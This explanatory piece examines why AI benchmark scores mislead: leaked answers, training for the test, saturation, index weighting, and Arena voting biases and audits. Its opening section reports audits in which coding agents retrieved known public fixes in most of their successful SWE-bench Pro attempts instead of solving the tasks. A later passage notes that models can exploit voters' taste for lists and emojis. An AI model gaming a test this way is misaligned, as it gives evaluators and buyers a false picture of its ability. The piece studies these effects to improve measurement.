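Programming agents can look up answers too, because SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that someone has already fixed in public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers. Cursor used a model to review the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The reviewing model could see the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project history supplied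 with the task.

Cursor then blocked both routes, so the agents could access only standard software libraries, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than a point.

Opus 4.8 probably didn't need most of the fixes it retrieved. It passed about 55% of all the tasks after retrieving a fix (63% of 87.1%), so its score would have fallen to about 32% if it had needed the fix every time. With the web blocked, its score fell by only 14 points, which suggests that it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks unaided. The true share may be higher, since blocking the web also removed documentation that the agent could legitimately have used.

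The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict with another audit. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found retrieved fixes in about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's in the sample it reviewed, but none for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 could have retrieved many fixes and still lost less than a point in Cursor's test if it could solve nearly all of those tasks anyway. The prompts may also have differed, and Cursor found that agents looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

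Blocking these routes changes the rankings in Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. These are five of the 18 entries in the full table, each a model at a particular effort setting.

| Model and effort setting | Score, open access | Rank | Score, routes blocked | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
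| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

Composer 2.5 went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it. Many of the smaller changes in rank could be due to chance, because 8th and 17th place in the blocked test are within 3.5 points of each other. The leader stayed the same, although its score fell by 9 points.

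Cursor benefits if people distrust public tests, because it runs a benchmark, CursorBench, that uses private code. But its own model finished last in the blocked test, so favouritism is unlikely to explain these results. Academic researchers have found a similar effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points once the researchers closed the leaks.

The 87.1% is also Cursor's own measurement. Anthropic published a score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, according to TerminalFeed. Subtracting 14 points from that figure isn't justified, because Anthropic's test setup may have left fewer fixes for the model to look up. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history from their test environments.

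Reading the record of a run shows what an agent looked up, but not what it remembered, and it can miss some lookups. The automatic detector that Wang and colleagues used found only 83% of the answer leaks that people identified on one benchmark. For commercial agents, the researchers could see the pages an agent visited but not the full record of its searches.

### Training for the test task

None of these methods shows whether one model was trained more for a test than another. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems addressed this by giving every model the same training for the test.

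In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

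Memorized test items probably don't explain the original gap. The usual method for ARC and HellaSwag checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and had the models choose one, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. They had become better at multiple-choice tests, with no clear sign that they knew more of the answers.

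In a larger experiment, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after equal preparation. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of 24% of the pairs of models before equal preparation and 12% after it.

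Equal preparation might have created this agreement simply by making the models more alike. To check, the researchers ranked the models on how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. With equal preparation, the average agreement between these rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74. The benchmark rankings after preparation therefore seem to reflect a general difference between the models.

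We can't assume that unequal preparation also causes half of the disagreement among frontier models. The models in this experiment had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, also found that one small model's score on a math benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice material.

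Wang and Heckel's own method needs only one question with a known answer. The model then trains on the benchmark's questions, using its most common answer to each as the target. Versions of a math model with extra reasoning training led the base model by an average of 27 points before this step, but the gap nearly vanished afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its lead, so equal preparation does not erase every difference.

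Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training for the test acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison is a good argument against calling the practice misconduct. But the runners had trained for the event that counted, whereas a benchmark is usually a proxy for other work.

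The value of practice depends on whether the improvement carries over to real work. If practice on simulated office tasks makes a model more useful in real offices, a test that cancels out the practice would underrate the model. If the improvement disappears when the answer options are removed, the score is misleading even though nobody broke a rule. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related test of detective stories. That looks like narrow learning, but the comparison is weak because Olmo scored close to chance on the detective stories.

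### Remedies and their costs

A held-out test is a benchmark whose items are hidden from the public and from model developers. This prevents most memorization and lookups, but outsiders can't check the answer key. FrontierMath was mostly private, and many of its errors went undetected. Digital Applied (2026) makes a similar objection to CursorBench, because Cursor does not disclose the number of items and has not released the items or the test software.

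Testing a closed model also means sending the items to its developer's servers. GSM1k's makers kept some problems in reserve in case the others leaked this way. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 so that outsiders could check it.

Comparing public and private scores can reveal a leak, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Morph reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both parts of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026, with 61.5% on the public part and 51.5% on a private part made from commercial code. Contamination could explain the ten-point gap, but so could harder private tasks. A private set also doesn't help against training for the test task, which raises scores on both public and private items.

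New test items have no existing answer for a model to memorize or look up. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE, Datacurve's programming benchmark, uses tasks that people wrote for it rather than bugs that someone had already fixed. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, 70% to 58%. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 leads 69.2% to 58.6% in the developers' own figures.

Retrieved fixes may not explain this reversal, because Opus 4.8 still led GPT-5.5 by more than 7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual after Cursor had blocked them. DeepSWE also gives shorter instructions than SWE-bench Pro and requires about 5.5 times as much code, so it may reward different skills. Fresh tests are expensive because skilled people have to write and check every task, then replace the tasks once they have spread online.

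Sealing the test environment is cheaper and works with existing items, but it removes tools that people use in real work. A sealed test is suitable for measuring whether a model can fix a bug by itself, and less so for predicting how well an agent will do in an office where it can search the web.

Preventing a model from looking up answers also requires blocking its access to the source of the questions. Wang and colleagues found no leaked answers when they tested the research agent Valyu on 100 MedQA questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database, they found leaks for 78% of the questions.

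Unsolved problems have no known answers to leak. A solution to one is strong evidence of ability, and anyone can check it if it comes with a computer-checkable proof. But nobody knows in advance how hard the problems are, or whether all of them can be solved. If two models each solve one problem out of 50, the result is weak evidence of which is better. And after someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it in training or look it up.

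## Saturation, unequal scales and combined indexes

The gap between two scores can mislead even when both are accurate and free of leaked answers. A three-point gap is a small difference in ability if both models score about 50%, but a large one if they score 95% and 98%. Developers of combined indexes, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Intelligence Index, also have to choose how to convert and weight the scores, and that choice can decide which of two close models ranks first.

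### Why a point is not worth the same everywhere

The logistic model comes from educational testing, where it helps examiners compare students who took different exams. It gives the chance P that a model gets an item right:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

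Suppose two models, with abilities of 1 and 2, take three tests. For simplicity, all the items within a test are equally hard.

| Difficulty of the test | Score at ability 1 | Score at ability 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 5 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

The two models are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the easiest test would think they were close rivals.

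A small gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. With 100 items per test, the 24-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors, while the gap on the easiest test is 1.2. The easiest test would need about nine times as many items to separate the models as clearly.

By the same arithmetic, raising a score from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of ability, but raising it from 95% to 98% takes more than 0.9. A chart of top scores over time will therefore flatten as it nears 100%, even if the models keep improving at a steady pace.

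Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so their scores can rise more gradually than the simple formula predicts. Epoch AI allows for this by giving each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes differ.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
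|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An improvement from 145 to 150 on the ECI corresponds to a gain of 10 points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it will be useful for a shorter time. Expected scores on it rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points, compared with 35 for WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

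*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that items of similar difficulty make a test sensitive within a narrow range. Items of very different difficulty cover a wide range, but the results are noisy because few items match any particular model's ability. Benchmark makers can't avoid this trade-off just by choosing items more carefully, but adding more items helps in both cases.

### Saturated benchmarks and benchmarks that are too hard

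In the example, the easiest test is saturated, since both models score near its ceiling. The hardest test has the opposite problem, because both score near zero.

A model can score near the top of one test and near the bottom of another. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker model by its ECI, scored 82% and 3%. The weaker model came out slightly ahead on the competition problems because both models failed nearly all of them.

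GDPx scores are still low. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November 2026, and Kan and colleagues argue that this leaves plenty of room to separate future models. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help much in separating weaker models today. Gemini 4 Carbon is fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon is sixth with 10.1%, a difference of less than two tasks if all tasks count equally.

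A benchmark can go from hard to nearly saturated within a year. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5. In the simple logistic model, this rise equals 2.6 units of ability. Another 2.6 units would raise the score to 98%, so an equally large improvement would add only 18 points instead of 57. The measured gain would probably be even smaller because some SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

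Evaluators replace tests that become saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in early September for this reason. Later that month, it introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GPT-6 Astra led with 59.1%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues were calling Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated too. However, they run a competing benchmark, which gives them an incentive to call it saturated, and the leading score in September was far below the top of the scale.

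Saturation isn't necessarily a fault. If a benchmark is sound and the leading models all score 98%, they can probably do what it tests. Knowing this is useful to a buyer who needs that skill, but it doesn't help them choose between the models.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, with others added to cover missing types such as multilingual tests. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but still far from that level, it calls this stagnation.

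To put a number on this, they take the gap between the first and fifth models and divide it by the standard error of the gap. Their saturation index is

index = exp(−R²)

where R is the result of that division. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models are tied, and it approaches 0 as they move apart. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

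The finding that nearly half were saturated depends heavily on how the researchers built the index. They treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models clustered around 20% get a high index, just as five clustered around 95% do. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be too hard for current models rather than too easy.

They also replace the number of items with its square root when they calculate the standard error, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A test with 500 items then counts as if it had 22. If its best model scores 80%, the index is "high" whenever the fifth model is within about 7 points. Under the usual formula, a 7-point gap would be more than two and a half standard errors, which is enough to tell the first model from the fifth.

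Using the full number of items can only lower the index. When the researchers tried it, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. So the order is much more reliable than the total of 29.

Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error, but it is also a real advantage of large tests. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of a similar age.

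The study found no meaningful difference between public and held-out benchmarks, and it warns benchmark makers against relying on secrecy to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were held out. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% range for the share of all held-out tests that are saturated would run from about 15% to 85%. The data therefore can't rule out that held-out tests last much longer than public ones, or much less time.

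Held-out tests are still likely to saturate, because models can get better at the work without seeing the items. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's score saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath, most of which is private. A held-out test is worth having because its scores are more believable until it saturates.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

No single benchmark can separate both weak and strong models, so Epoch links many benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. A small example with invented scores shows how it works.

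| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 73% | 27% |

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the difficulty of test 1 at 0. In the logistic model, X's score of 88% on test 1 puts its ability two units above that difficulty, at 2. X's 27% on test 2 puts that test one unit above X, at 3. Y's 73% on test 2 puts Y one unit above the test, at 4, and Y's 27% on test 3 puts that test one unit above Y, at 5.

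Y is therefore 2 units ahead of X, although they have only one test in common. The model also predicts the missing scores, about 98% for Y on test 1 and about 5% for X on test 3.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores at once. The formula is the same as before, except that the slope multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

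For each model, the current version reports the average of the plausible values it estimates and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. For OpenAI's o3, the average is 147.1 and the range is 145.3 to 148.5. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it rates a model, because scores outside those limits are weak evidence of ability.

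The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they assumed it for simplicity. Their predictions were good for most benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

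Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had scored well on them, so most of the data came from the flat part of the curve near zero. The index ranks Google's models among others, and Google DeepMind paid for the research and employs two of its five authors, although Epoch says the index is its own independent product.

### How the Intelligence Index and GDPx combine scores

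The Intelligence Index is much simpler to calculate. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis groups nine benchmarks into four categories and gives each category a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Benchmarks and their share of the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
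| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka, who publishes profiles of language models, reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge on version 5.0. The average of these four scores is the model's index score, 26.0. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell that the model scores about three times as high in knowledge work as in science. Even the category scores don't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science, because the science tests may be harder.

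AA-Briefcase results are ratings, like the Arena's, so Artificial Analysis has to convert them before combining them with percentages. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points then becomes 5 points on the benchmark and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 1.5 index points, so the divisor works like a second weight, which the table doesn't show.

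A benchmark's influence on a combined index also depends on how far apart the models score on it. Suppose a saturated benchmark has 50% of the weight and two models score 96% and 98% on it. It adds only 1 point to the gap between them on the index. A harder benchmark with 10% of the weight adds 3 points if they score 40% and 70%. A benchmark therefore loses influence on the ranking as it saturates, even if its weight stays the same.

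For GDPx, Kan and colleagues had to decide which kinds of work to include. They object to choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They expect AI's effects to be very uneven, since many tasks don't justify the price of the best models, so they looked for fields where the most capable models would matter most. They chose these 11:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
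- software engineering, cybersecurity, alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI)
- biology, finance, law and quantitative trading

They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, and had 14 specialised partners help make the tasks.

This is a sensible way to follow the most advanced uses of AI, but it makes the total less relevant to, say, a housing association. The results for individual fields can't fully make up for that, because 206 tasks in 11 fields is an average of about 19 per field, and a score of 20% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points.

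Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking. It leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes block the models, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be defended as correct. The full ranking is better for a buyer who will use the models with the filters on, and the reduced one for estimating what a model could do without them. An OpenAI model leads both rankings.

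### Weights and close races

Suppose model A scores 90 in math and 60 in code, and model B scores 70 and 76.

| Weight of math / code | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75 | 73 | A |
| 40% / 60% | 72 | 73.6 | B |

A leads by 20 points in math and B leads by 16 in code. If w is the weight of math and 1 − w is the weight of code, the totals are equal when 20w = 16(1 − w), so w is 4/9, or about 44%. A ranks first above that weight and B below it. No weighting is neutral, because choosing equal weights is also a judgment about how much math and code matter. The order would be safe from a change of weights only if one model led in both subjects.

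Changing the scale can also reverse the result. With weights of 40% for math and 60% for code, B is ahead on the percentage scale. If we convert the scores to abilities with the logistic model, A's lead in math is worth 1.35 units and B's lead in code is worth 0.75, so the same weights put A ahead by about 0.09 units. The gap between 70% and 90% is only slightly larger than the gap between 60% and 76% in percentage points, but almost twice as large in the logistic model.

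In September, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced two benchmarks that together carried 15% of the weight, and the models tied at 53, although neither company had released a new model. Astra scored higher on both new benchmarks, and its 7.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone was worth 0.7 points on the index. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the change, since it wanted harder tasks and more private ones.

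Epoch's results for the same two models show that an overall score can hide differences between fields. Astra led by 166 to 164 on the general ECI, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 on the math version, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 16 September. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then estimates the models' abilities again using only the benchmarks in one field. Fable's 167 therefore means that its software results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general ECI of 167.

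A software company would therefore have reason to prefer Fable, even though Astra has the higher overall score. The difference is unlikely to be a chance result from one release. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software benchmarks than expected from their general ECI.

But Astra's 170 in math and 164 in software only compare it with other language models in each field, so they don't show that it is better at math than at programming. Epoch also scales the field versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster in math or in software. A field score may be based on as few as two benchmarks, which makes it less certain than the general score.

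### Why benchmark scores agree, and when they stop agreeing

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

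One reason is that training with more computing power tends to improve a model at many tasks at once. Newer models also benefit from better training methods, and their developers want them to be good at programming, math and office work. Rankings agree less when models have had unequal practice for particular tests, which is why the rankings in the experiment by Hardt's group became more alike once every model had the same practice.

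The range of models in the comparison also has a large effect. Let G be the spread (standard deviation) of general ability among the models, and S the spread of the strengths and weaknesses that affect only one test. If S is the same for two unrelated tests, the correlation between their results is about

G² / (G² + S²)

Suppose S is 1. For models released over many years, G might be 3, which gives a correlation of 0.9. For the leading models of a single season, G might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The two tests are the same in both cases, but almost all the agreement in the first case came from comparing old models with new ones.

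Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its METR Time Horizons data set includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Its Fiction.liveBench data set covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025. In Epoch's published scores, with both models at high effort, o3 led by 84% to 82% on OTIS Mock AIME, but o4-mini led by 17% to 10% on an early version of FrontierMath. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 6% and 0% on the same tests. Adding GPT-4o makes the benchmarks look more consistent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between o3 and o4-mini.

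A high correlation across all models is therefore good evidence that models have generally improved over the years, but weak evidence that the top two models on one benchmark will rank in the same order on another.

### Index versions and refits

Mixing scores from different versions of an index can reverse the order of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index in June and 50 on version 4.3 in September. Someone who compared the June score with GPT-6 Astra's September score of 53 would conclude that Astra was 7 points worse, when it was 3 points better on version 4.3. The November scores for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are from version 5, so they can't be compared with any of these.

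Even within one version of the index, the component scores may not add up to the total. When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the index, it freezes the model's AA-Briefcase rating there, but the rating on the benchmark's own page can keep changing. Raschka therefore copies the total instead of calculating it from the component scores.

People usually quote ECI scores without a version number, so the date matters more. An earlier set of Epoch's results lists o3 at about 144, and a later one lists it at 147. Epoch has added benchmarks and changed its statistical method. According to Aigazine, by March 2026 it had also begun using each model's best result across all settings instead of rating the settings separately. Any of these changes could have contributed to the shift. Three points is more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in September, so comparing an old score for one model with a new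 score for the other could easily have reversed their order.

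## Selective testing and reporting

An accurate score can still mislead if its publisher chose it from several, which statisticians call a selection effect. Before launching Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest rating among them would probably have been about two standard errors too high. There is less evidence that developers publish false scores. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models with its own results, and none differed by more than chance could explain.

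### What a developer gets to choose

Training usually produces several candidate versions of a model, and the developer picks one. The developer also picks the settings for each test, the benchmarks to include in its announcement and the rival models to list next to its own.

A model's score depends on which variant and setting are tested. If customers get the same variant at the same setting, the score is misleading only to the extent that it reflects luck (the winner's curse). Otherwise, it measures a product they can't buy.

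Choosing which benchmarks and rival models to report doesn't change any score, but it changes what readers compare each score with. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. If one developer publishes only the ten that its model won, the table shows its model winning every benchmark. Had the developer named ten benchmarks before testing, its model would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5¹⁰) of winning all ten by luck. The table therefore looks like overwhelming evidence that its model is better, although the full results are a tie.

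### How the Arena turns votes into ratings

The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logistic formula from educational testing with an opponent in place of a test item:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A))

Here β is a model's strength. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they never met. The Arena then stretches the strengths onto a scale like the one for chess, where

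P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and R is the rating. The Arena has listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at 1317. The gap is 189 points, so voters should prefer Fable 5 about 75% of the time. The small model costs less than a three-hundredth as much and should still win one vote in four.

The leaders are much closer together. On one leaderboard, the Arena lists the first model at 1550 and the tenth at 1514, which means voters would prefer the first to the tenth about 55% of the time. The Arena now also shows a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank a model could have, given the uncertainty in all the ratings. The model ranked fourth on that leaderboard could be anywhere from third to eleventh.

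### What voters reward besides correctness

Visitors can ask anything, and often nobody checks whether the answers are true. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured how much presentation affects the votes. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as if style were another player with its own strength. For length, they used

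(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

With this measure, a 20-token gap is scored as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold type or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

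The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Some answers are long because they show their working, and the adjustment treats part of that advantage as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to run randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting.

Tone matters too. In a later analysis, the Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That win rate equals a 100-point difference in rating, almost three times the gap between first and tenth place on the leaderboard above. The very positive answers may also have been better in other ways, so tone alone could have a smaller effect. On average, neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. The Arena suggests that very negative answers did well because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

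Other studies suggest that people can prefer an attractive answer to a correct one. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit a preference for lists, bold text and emojis to rank higher on the Arena. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That doesn't prove the voters were wrong, and Surge benefits if people distrust free votes because it sells human evaluations of AI models.

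In May 2026, the Arena found two more such biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena now corrects for both as it does for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

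These corrections make the ratings more informative about content, but the ratings still measure preference rather than accuracy. An Arena rating is good evidence for someone building a chatbot meant to be enjoyable, but much weaker evidence for someone who needs correct legal citations.

### An audit of the Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the Arena using data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main complaint is that the Arena let a few companies privately test many unreleased models and publish only the score of the one they chose.

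The Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them on the website itself. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 pairs of answers and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google and none to academic labs. Meta had 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Meta's count is high partly because the period ended just before it launched Llama 4.

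Meta then took second place on the public leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released for download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement from the Arena saying that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The model fell on the leaderboard when the Arena later adjusted its ratings for tone and emojis. Submitting a different version is a more serious problem than luck, because customers could not use the model with the high rating.

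Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. Companies whose models appear on the Arena receive visitors' requests, which they can use to improve their models. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

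To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained one small model in three ways, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, where GPT-4o chose between each version's answer and Llama-3.1-8B's.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
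|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. This looks like the effect of training for the test task, which is plausible because visitors repeat some requests. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But the experiment didn't compare Arena data with an equal amount of other real conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at chatting in general.

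The last complaint is about retired models. The Arena listed 47 as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors. Open models were somewhat more likely to be retired (88% to 89%, against 80% of proprietary ones). Retirement can distort ratings because users' requests change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English requests. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

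The researchers have an interest in the outcome because the first author and the senior authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The study began after Cohere noticed that visitors were seeing one of its models less often than proprietary ones. The paper discloses this. Other authors are at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also develops open models. The paper's counts of private tests are still credible because the Arena disputed much of the paper in its reply but not that Meta had tested many variants.

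### How much luck 27 attempts can buy

The sharpest disagreement is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best. They report a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and 50 points from 20 in another. The Arena correctly objects that such figures depend on how different the researchers assumed the variants to be.

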